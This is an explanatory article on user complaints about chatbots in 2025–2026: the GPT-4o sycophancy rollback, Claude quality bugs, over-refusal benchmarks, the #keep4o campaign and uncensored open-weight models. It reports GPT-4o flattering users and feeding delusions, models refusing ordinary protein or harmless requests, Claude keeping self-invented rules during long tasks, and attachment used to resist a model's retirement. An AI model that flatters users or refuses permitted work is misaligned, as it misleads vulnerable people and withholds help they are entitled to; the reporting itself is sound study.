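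OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of the company's response. Staff watched user feedback and other signals for two days and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

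The fault came partly from users' ratings. During one stage of training, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. OpenAI thought that these ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

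OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' approval. These testers noticed something before forum users did, but the forum users' complaints were harder to overrule.

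Ordinary users liked the model in the A/B test but criticized it on forums. One likely reason is that people in an A/B test see only their own conversations and enjoy being complimented. Forum readers can see the chatbot giving the same praise to everybody, including people with terrible ideas.

Journalists took up the problem almost as quickly as OpenAI fixed it. By April 30, several had contacted the programmer Simon Willison about covering it, he noted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it, so users who sensed a change had no notice to check. The company promised to announce even small updates, test for sycophancy, and let problems with a model's personality block a launch.

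### Delusions that chatbots encouraged

That spring, users in a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt-induced psychosis" described partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using the chatbot, according to NDTV's *Experts Alarmed After Some ChatGPT Users Experience Bizarre Delusions*. Around the same time, r/accelerate's moderators were banning users with similar beliefs.

Rolling Stone published a feature on the stories in early May, and other outlets retold it, including Futurism (Tangermann, *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*). On May 20 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, added an entry to its incident monitor, *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), which relies on Reddit testimonies and the Rolling Stone feature. Someone who found all of these might count five sources, though they mostly repeat the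 same testimony.

Companies' feedback buttons are bad at catching this fault. A person who believes a chatbot has chosen them as a prophet has no reason to press thumbs-down, and their worried spouse can't rate the conversation. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* supports this explanation. Of its 185 reports, 95 came from affected people and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Loss of insight, meaning that the person doesn't recognize their beliefs as a symptom, was 38 percentage points more common in the second-hand reports. The researchers suggest that poor insight may keep people from reporting their own delusions, though second-hand reports may also describe worse cases.

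The reports don't show that the April update caused the delusions. Only 86 included a date for when the harm began, and most of those fell between April and September 2025. The researchers noted that in April OpenAI released the sycophantic update and let ChatGPT remember past conversations, but that growing use of chatbots might also explain the cluster. The update lasted less than a week, so it can't directly account for harm that began in August. The support group that collected the reports opened its form only that August, when people would have remembered recent cases best.

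OpenAI published its own estimate on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that about 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts the first figure to roughly 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Some of them would have been ill without a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

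It is also uncertain because software that searches for something rare produces many false alarms. If 100 of every million messages truly show such signs, software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 1,090 messages, only about 8% of them correctly. OpenAI compared this problem to screening for a rare disease.

OpenAI had also written more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations about mental health. According to its automated grading, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and the updated version in 92%. Because the conversations were so difficult, the 27% doesn't describe ordinary use. Still, months after the Reddit thread, OpenAI had released a model that often failed in the situations the thread described. It has since added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release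 tests.

### Claude in August and September 2025

Users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining in early August 2025 that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirmed the decline in mid-September and attributed it to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model.

On August 5, Anthropic's servers began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The bug affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

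A fault in 0.8% of requests would have affected about 80 requests in a test of 10,000 if Anthropic had sent the test through the same servers as users' traffic. It evidently wasn't always doing that, because it promised afterward to run quality tests continuously on the live system. Tests could also miss the fault because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task correctly.

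Forum users were confused too, because a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to keep being sent there. One person might get poor responses all afternoon while another saw no problem. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one misdirected message, so most could honestly reply that Claude was working normally for them.

Anthropic acknowledged that it knew online complaints were increasing, but it had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints spiked on August 29, engineers didn't at first suspect that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

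Anthropic fixed the bugs in stages from September 2. On September 12 it announced on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. Five days later it published the full explanation, in which it denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 also involved Anthropic. For weeks, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. On April 23 the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

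- **Less reasoning.** On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. It told users about this inside the product.
- **Lost reasoning.** On March 26, it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things.
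- **Shorter messages.** On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. This made its code worse.

Anthropic's code reviews, automated tests and internal use of the program all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments hid it from staff. Anthropic thanked the users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online, and said they had made the fixes possible.

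Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that, as users remembered it, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some said the company had "gaslit" them. Many also suspected it was secretly saving computing power, which Anthropic denied.

Outside measurements were mixed. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The security company Veracode found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are almost the same, although Nolan cites them as signs of a decline. The rate for OpenAI's models was lower, at around 30%, but that difference doesn't show whether Claude got worse in March.

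The table compares how long the faults lasted.

| Fault | Began | Company reversed or fixed it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | April 24, 2025 | April 28, 2025 (rollback began) | 4 |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 |
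| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code writes too briefly | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 |

The flattery reached every user of the default model within two days, and anyone could recognize it in a screenshot. The misdirected requests affected few people at first, and the only symptom was worse answers. The lower reasoning setting lasted longest, probably because Anthropic had chosen it and took a month to accept that users disliked the tradeoff.

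### Complaints about models that had not changed

People also complain that a model has got worse when it hasn't. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for one, a tie, or "both are bad" before the site reveals the models' names.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed, such as dated releases that the developer promises not to alter. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

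The researchers explain the result with a simple model. A voter sees two answers of quality $q_A$ and $q_B$ and has a minimum standard $r$. The voter rejects both if

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter whose standard is 5 accepts the better answer. If better models later raise that standard to 7, the voter rejects both, though the first answer is still better than the second. Consistent with this, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, while rejections kept rising.

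Individual Arena voters gave more "both are bad" votes over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were stricter on their first vote than people who had arrived in 2023. This rise remained when the researchers controlled for the language, length and difficulty of the prompts. However, they identified voters by network address, didn't have the text of the prompts or answers, and couldn't tell whether voters had raised their standards or were reading more closely. Arena's visitors also like comparing models, so other users' standards may rise more slowly.

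A forum post saying that ChatGPT "got dumber" is like a "both are bad" vote on Chatbot Arena, because the writer compares today's answer with a remembered standard. Forums would therefore fill with such posts even if companies never changed their models. Any particular complaint could still be right. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than in March.

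Some complaints remain unresolved. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports that in an Android Authority poll in autumn 2026, more than 60% of about 1,200 voters thought Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months, while nearly a fifth had noticed no decline. The voters chose to take part, and nobody offered a measurement to support the complaint. The result could reflect users' rising standards or a change in the service. Gemini may choose a model according to the difficulty of the request, and it can move paying users to a weaker one after they reach a limit.

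### How to tell a real decline from a false alarm

Forum users can check whether a model has gotten worse by comparing it with something that hasn't changed. The Arena researchers did this for 18 fixed models, 17 of which seemed to be getting significantly worse. When they subtracted the monthly change measured on pairs of other fixed models, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Suppose rejections of a company's model rise by six points in two months while rejections of fixed models rise by three and a half. Only the remaining two and a half points could reflect a decline in the company's model.

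Few forum users have such data, but many have old answers. Someone who saved a reply from March can rerun the prompt in April and ask other people which reply is better, without telling them which is which. Those people compare the two replies directly instead of judging one against a remembered standard, and direct comparisons are the kind of judgment that held steady on Arena.

One prompt isn't enough to show that a model has gotten worse, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time, it will fail twice in a row 4% of the time. Among 1,000 people who each try a favorite prompt twice, about 40 would see two failures from a model that hadn't changed, and they are the most likely to post. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 prompts on each version. A fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900, which helps explain why Anthropic's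 earlier tests didn't detect the damage from the 25-word limit, a 3% drop on one of the company's tests.

Complaints caused by users' rising standards build slowly, whereas a faulty update causes a jump on a particular day, often with a specific symptom such as forgetting earlier steps. Reports are also more useful when they name the exact product. In spring 2026 the changes affected Claude Code but not Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access the model directly. A developer who tested through the API would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that Claude Code users were imagining things.

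A chatbot's explanation of why it failed is not reliable evidence. In November 2026 several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, and some cited its admissions as proof. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* quotes the startup founder Drew Breunig, who said that the model almost always apologizes after a failed session, even if its decision was right. A member of Anthropic's communications team denied any intent to sabotage and blamed mistakes and excessive caution, in which Claude keeps following rules it has made up during long tasks.

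The accusers had some reason for suspicion. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had released the model in June with hidden limits on some requests, then withdrew them after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. Anthropic apologized for choosing invisible ones and promised that users would see every time the system passed a request to an older model. A company's denial is therefore useful evidence, but it can't replace a test.

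### Where complaints go

Companies read the forums at least some of the time. Anthropic mentioned online complaints in both of its explanations. In 2026 it opened an account on X to explain changes to developers, and planned to post the same updates on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy case refers only to "user feedback", which may mean ratings inside ChatGPT. Neither company has described a system for counting and sorting forum posts.

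When a user reports a problem through the product, engineers can get the conversation itself, which Anthropic's privacy rules otherwise make hard to access. Other users never see the report, though, so they can't tell how many people have the same problem. A forum post is visible to everyone, but it usually leaves out the full conversation, the settings or the model version.

| Channel | Who sees the report | Main weakness |
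|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Anyone | Often lacks the details needed to reproduce the fault |
| Feedback inside the product | The company | Users can't find others with the same problem |
| The Human Line Project's form | The support group, and researchers it shares reports with | Nobody verifies the reports, and many have no date |
| OECD incident monitor | Anyone | Depends on earlier press coverage |

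The Human Line Project, the support group that collected the 185 reports of harm, asks relatives on its form which chatbot the person used but not which version, so researchers can't match cases precisely to updates. It also asks whether the person called the AI conscious, alive or a real person, which may be one reason a conscious AI was the most common theme among the delusions.

The OECD's monitor records incidents better than it detects them. Its entry on ChatGPT delusions appeared after the Reddit thread and the press coverage. Software wrote the entry's summary and the reasons for calling the case an incident. The entry doesn't show how many people the delusions affected, but it is public, so a regulator can find the case without reading r/ChatGPT.

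The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. A flattering chatbot or a forgetful programming tool would not normally qualify. Four of the 185 reports described a suicide, which could qualify if the chatbot had directly or indirectly led to the death.

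## Why many users see safety training as censorship

Some chatbot behavior that users report as a fault is deliberate. A company may want its chatbot to refuse a question about a drug dose, while the person who asked feels treated as a suspect. Many users on r/ChatGPT, r/LocalLLaMA, r/CharacterAI and similar forums call such refusals censorship.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue almost any kind of text. The company then trains it on example conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests. Later, the company trains it to give answers preferred by human raters or by another model applying written principles. The model generalizes from this training and sometimes refuses harmless requests too.

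*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. The wording resembles a question about killing a snake, so a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests more often may refuse this one too.

Companies also run separate filters on requests and answers, and users often can't tell whether a filter or the model stopped them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to sort refusals by the reason given. The judges put 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models in one category, an appeal to safety policy. This suggested to the researchers that a filter was sending a few stock messages without reasoning about each case.

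Users also don't see the harmful requests that the system stops. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the system refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 95 harmful and 1,998 harmless ones. About 95% of the people it refuses have a legitimate complaint, even though it stops nearly all harmful requests. A forum where refused users compare screenshots will therefore make the system look useless.

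### What users object to

The word "censorship" covers several complaints, and an answer to one may not answer another.

The simplest reason is that models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives two examples from Meta's Llama-3-8B. The model refused to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. It also refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

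Moralizing is a separate complaint, because a model can answer at length and still not help. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it dwells on risks or ethics and gives off-target advice. In the *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) experiment, flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgments, compared with 0.04% for the user's intent. A company could therefore reduce resentment by offering the safe part of an answer.

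Some early users of DeepSeek R1 resented its political restrictions, the kind of restriction closest to the ordinary meaning of censorship. Pan and Xu, cited by Weidener and colleagues, found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese substantially more often than other models do. Chinese law regulates what these models may say, whereas an American company whose model won't write erotica is making its own choice, and its customers can switch to another company.

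Critics reply that a few companies now answer questions people used to take to a library or a search engine, so a company's rule can have much the same effect as a government's. That argument is weaker while models differ as much as they do now, because when one chatbot refuses a question, the user can often get an answer from another within a minute.

Switching is harder for people who are attached to a particular chatbot. In February 2023 Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Fabes (2026) recounts in *Me and My Bot* that users described losing a partner and that moderators of the Replika subreddit posted suicide-prevention resources. The company began restoring the feature within weeks, and its chief executive acknowledged that users' companions had changed personality.

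Members of r/CharacterAI, a forum about a service where people chat with invented characters, have complained for years about its filter on sexual content. But sex isn't the main topic on companion forums. Fabes summarizes a study by Chang and colleagues of more than 3,300 posts about romantic AI companions. Only 6% were explicitly positive about intimacy, and most were about technical problems, moderation, company policy or unwanted behavior by the bots. Fabes's sample included 2,500 posts in which people discussed their own bot, and 21% of these were about continuity, such as a changed personality or lost memories.

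Finally, many users object on principle, because they think adults should decide what they read and what their own computers do. This view is strongest on r/LocalLLaMA, whose members run models on their own machines. A more accurate filter would not satisfy people who hold it, because they object to the company making the decision at all.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model requests that sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest, an early set, has 250 such prompts, all written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000. Because the prompts are deliberately tricky, the results overstate how often models refuse in everyday use.

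Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts, and two of the larger models also judged the answers. On OR-Bench, models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests. A model's refusal rate on these requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it complied with harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
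|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata-7B did badly on both, which supports the forums' claim that many refusals do nothing for safety. But these models are small and mostly older, and their makers had less reason to worry about misuse than the makers of the strongest models.

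Weidener and colleagues tested 19 more capable models in May 2026. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the protein involved. One version used an ordinary human protein, another a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third a protein from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. Each model answered every prompt five times. A separate set contained 15 open requests for help with causing harm, which any well-aligned model should refuse.

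| Model | Refused, ordinary protein | Refused, most tightly controlled protein | Refused, openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

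Grok 4.20 best distinguished ordinary proteins from tightly controlled ones, with a gap of 79 percentage points between its refusal rates. Claude's gap shrank from 67 points in Opus 4.6 to 23 in Opus 4.7 because the newer model refused far more work on ordinary proteins. Opus 4.6 already refused all of the most dangerous requests, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them. Mistral Large 3 almost never refused, even when requests were openly harmful.

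The test covers one field, and refusing prompts about the most tightly controlled proteins isn't always right, since those prompts described legitimate research. Newer models have also replaced most of the models it tested. *GlobeBench* (2026), an October test of how well models simulate an environment in text, includes later versions of Claude. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%. Opus 5 refused 64% and Opus 5.5 refused 41%. Nearly all these refusals cited a restriction on harmful cybersecurity content, and no other company's model refused an item. Some items may have involved real hacking, so these rates don't measure over-refusal alone, but they show how much refusals can change between versions of one company's models.

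Explaining a legitimate purpose doesn't always reduce refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models tested on criminal-law material refused more often when prompts referred to legal authority. The paper also cites a similar finding about explicit authorization in cybersecurity. A prosecutor who explains the job may therefore be refused more often than someone who just asks.

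### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest protest of this kind began on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days, for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Within hours, users were posting petitions and farewells under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers.

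*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14. Two researchers read every post and marked whether it showed practical dependence, meaning the person relied on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, or attachment, meaning the person treated it as a companion.

- Practical dependence appeared in 192 posts (13%). One person who used GPT-4o as a creative partner called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".
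- Attachment appeared in 402 posts (27%). One user wrote of a named companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."
- Both appeared in 93 posts (6.3%), which the other two counts include.

Practical dependence and attachment overlapped more than chance would produce. Of the posts that showed practical dependence, 48% also showed attachment, compared with 24% of the rest. Many people evidently treated the same chatbot as both a colleague and a friend. Most posts (59%) received none of the study's ten labels, so these two groups don't include all protesters.

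Lai also asked why private disappointment became a public campaign. Software searched the posts for language about losing a choice and for language about rights, such as consent or a say in the company's decisions. Rights language appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a lost choice and 15% of the others. It appeared in 52% of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Language about grief and friendship did not follow this pattern.

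Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn complaints into demands. The evidence is suggestive, but complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to it, and 31 posts are very few. The 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts, about four each, and people write public posts partly for effect.

Users often said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, disputes this. Users' grief over losing GPT-4o is still real, since someone can miss a familiar voice even if its replacement scores as well on empathy.

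### How GPT-4o was retired

Paying users got GPT-4o back, but OpenAI soon limited its use. In late August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over ChatGPT's conversations with him. On September 2 OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On September 27 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Many protesters thought OpenAI was quietly taking GPT-4o away again.

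On November 6 an OpenAI employee known as roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." Roon treated the model as a danger while its users were describing it as a friend. Roon later deleted the post.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it had restored the model because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. It now considered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 good enough replacements, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the response as a second user revolt.

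The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o because it is a share of all users, including those who couldn't choose the model. If one user in 20 pays for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the option. Even at 2%, most people who could have kept using GPT-4o had moved on.

OpenAI promised in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the models would remain available to developers through its API. On February 17 it removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, but kept a dated version from November 2024.

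*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a much longer stretch of the campaign than Lai, with 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42% they wanted GPT-4o kept or restored, and in 21% they opposed changes to its behavior, including safety measures and rerouting. Users asked for more control over which model they used in about 20% of these posts, and for compensation or similar redress in only 1%. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and had not finished checking the results, so small differences between these shares are unreliable.

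### Open-weight models with refusals removed

Companies cannot retire a model once people have downloaded it. Nearly 1,000 of the posts in Wu's collection demanded long-term preservation or independent use of GPT-4o, including the release of its weights. Other people remove the refusals from models that companies have published.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run at home. At least 1,055 accounts published the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one, while three accounts made 52% of the copies. New originals averaged about 89 a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterward, as the skill needed to make them fell.

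*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. The most downloaded, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its maker released without safeguards. People downloaded it for many reasons, so its total is weak evidence of demand for models without refusals. One person or program can also download the same model many times.

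Supporters argue that software on a person's own computer should obey its owner, as a word processor does, and that running a model locally keeps private material private. Courts and law firms may want both, because they work with confidential descriptions of crimes that a cautious model won't discuss. Novelists and people who study hate speech have similar needs. Some users want to remove restrictions imposed by a government. In February 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, released a version of DeepSeek R1 modified to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons.

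Researchers have found mixed uses for such models. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended them. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. The researchers classified 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 for the sorting and didn't check a sample by hand. The 25% is also a share of applications, so it doesn't show how often people use the models to cause harm.

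### The safety reply

The main argument for refusing too often is that mistakes don't cost the same in both directions. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $h$ the cost of refusing a harmless one, and $H$ the extra harm from answering a harmful one. Refusing is better when $pH > (1-p)h$, or

$$p > \frac{h}{h+H}$$

If answering a dangerous user would do 10,000 times as much harm as mistakenly refusing an innocent one, the company should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 10,000. At that threshold, it would knowingly refuse thousands of innocent people for each dangerous one. If answering would do only ten times as much harm, it should refuse only above a 9% chance. The same rule supports strict limits on weapons and loose ones on swearing or erotica. $H$ includes only the harm that the answer adds, so it is small when a web search would turn up the same information.

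The case for refusing requests is strongest with weapons, because the victims never agreed to the risk. Weidener and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 scored better than 94% of expert virologists on a test in their own specialties. But in a laboratory trial that areoform cited on Hacker News, models from mid-2025 didn't significantly help novices with the core tasks. Even a strict threshold doesn't justify every refusal. Opus 4.7's additional refusals on ordinary proteins took up researchers' time without stopping any more of the most dangerous requests.

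Downloadable models without refusals weaken the case for refusals in commercial chatbots, since a determined person can use one of them instead. But 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found were for models with three to eight billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a home computer and usually much less capable than the leading commercial systems. Refusals therefore matter most for tasks that a commercial model can do and free models can't.

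Self-harm is a harder case for people who believe adults should decide for themselves, because the person at risk is the user. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found that Reddit users valued chatbots for being always available and not judging them. Users in these discussions also worried about dependence and unreliable advice. People attached to a chatbot may judge that attachment poorly. One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* warned that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) similarly argues that attachment makes it harder to withdraw old models, even when they have known safety weaknesses.

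A sudden safety change can also hurt vulnerable people, as Replika's did. A company that thinks its users are dangerously attached has more reason than others to give notice and make the change gradually.

The argument for adult choice doesn't apply to minors. Lin and colleagues found applications that use uncensored models to produce sexual content involving children, and almost nobody on these forums defends such content. Adults object to the side effects of protecting minors, because a service that can't tell a 15-year-old from a 40-year-old has to treat both as children or both as adults. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

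### Which complaints companies have accepted

Companies have most fully accepted the complaint about refusals of harmless requests, at least in principle. Weidener and colleagues note that companies now advertise lower rates of false refusal. A new version can still be worse, as Opus 4.7 was. OpenAI has also accepted the complaint about moralizing. Under its published 2024 rules for its models' behavior, refusals were supposed to be short and never preachy.

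On October 14, 2025, Altman admitted that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. He promised to relax them in most cases, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (2026). He also promised erotica for verified adults that December. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026) reported that OpenAI later moved the date to the first quarter of 2026 and then stopped giving one. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quoted a spokesperson who said that other work mattered to more users and that OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults".

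That principle depends on knowing who is an adult. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software, introduced in January, that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and adds safeguards if so. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers have a new reason to complain, because they get those safeguards too.

OpenAI has conceded less on users' consent to model changes. It restored GPT-4o for six months and gave about two weeks' notice before retiring it, but it kept the right to switch models during sensitive conversations. It has conceded least on permanent access. According to Wu, as of August 2026 it still had not offered developers a dated copy of the last version of GPT-4o, let alone its weights.

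## Anti-AI subreddits and communities led by artists

Unlike the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o running, members of some Reddit forums want companies to stop making AI systems. Their opposition began with image generation.

### From a state fair to r/antiai

In 2022 Jason Allen won a blue ribbon for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with an image he made with Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. *AI-Generated Art Won a Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* (Roose, 2022) reported that Allen told angry artists he hadn't broken any rules. In January 2023 several artists and, separately, the photo agency Getty Images sued makers of image generators.

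By then, Reddit users were starting forums about the dispute. Zhang and colleagues identified 21 subreddits devoted to opposing AI, defending it or arguing about it. The number of monthly posts in these subreddits with enough text to analyze rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 three years later.

r/ArtistHate supports artists, despite its name. r/DefendingAIArt opposes it, and the two camps argue on r/aiwars, which was already running in the first half of 2023, when Qi and colleagues collected comments there.

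r/antiai is newer, with a first post in March 2025. That month OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator, and users covered social media with imitations of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Posts to the 21 forums rose by 141%. By June 2026 r/antiai's 47,035 posts outnumbered the 17,966 on r/ArtistHate, 31,936 on r/DefendingAIArt and 16,451 on r/aiwars over the study's three and a half years.

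Moderators of r/DefendingAIArt forbid debate, according to *Inside the heated subreddit where AI-generated art is celebrated over 'pencil slop'* (2026), and members who want to debate go to r/aiwars. Some anti-AI moderators are as strict. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI forum announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down.

### Why members object, and what defenders answer

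The oldest complaint is that companies trained image generators on artists' work without asking or paying. In response, an infographic pinned on r/DefendingAIArt compares training to looking at a finished picture and learning from it, which anyone may do for free. The comparison leaves out scale, because someone who studies an illustrator for years becomes one more competitor, while a company that trains a model can sell imitations to millions of people at once. Those sales would hurt the illustrator's income even if the model learned exactly as a person does.

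Another pinned post on r/DefendingAIArt lists court cases in which judges dismissed copyright claims against AI companies. But Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had illegally copied. One of them, O'Connell, was still waiting for several thousand dollars from the settlement in September (*For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, 2026). The settlement was about pirated copies, so it doesn't establish that companies must pay to train on work they obtained lawfully.

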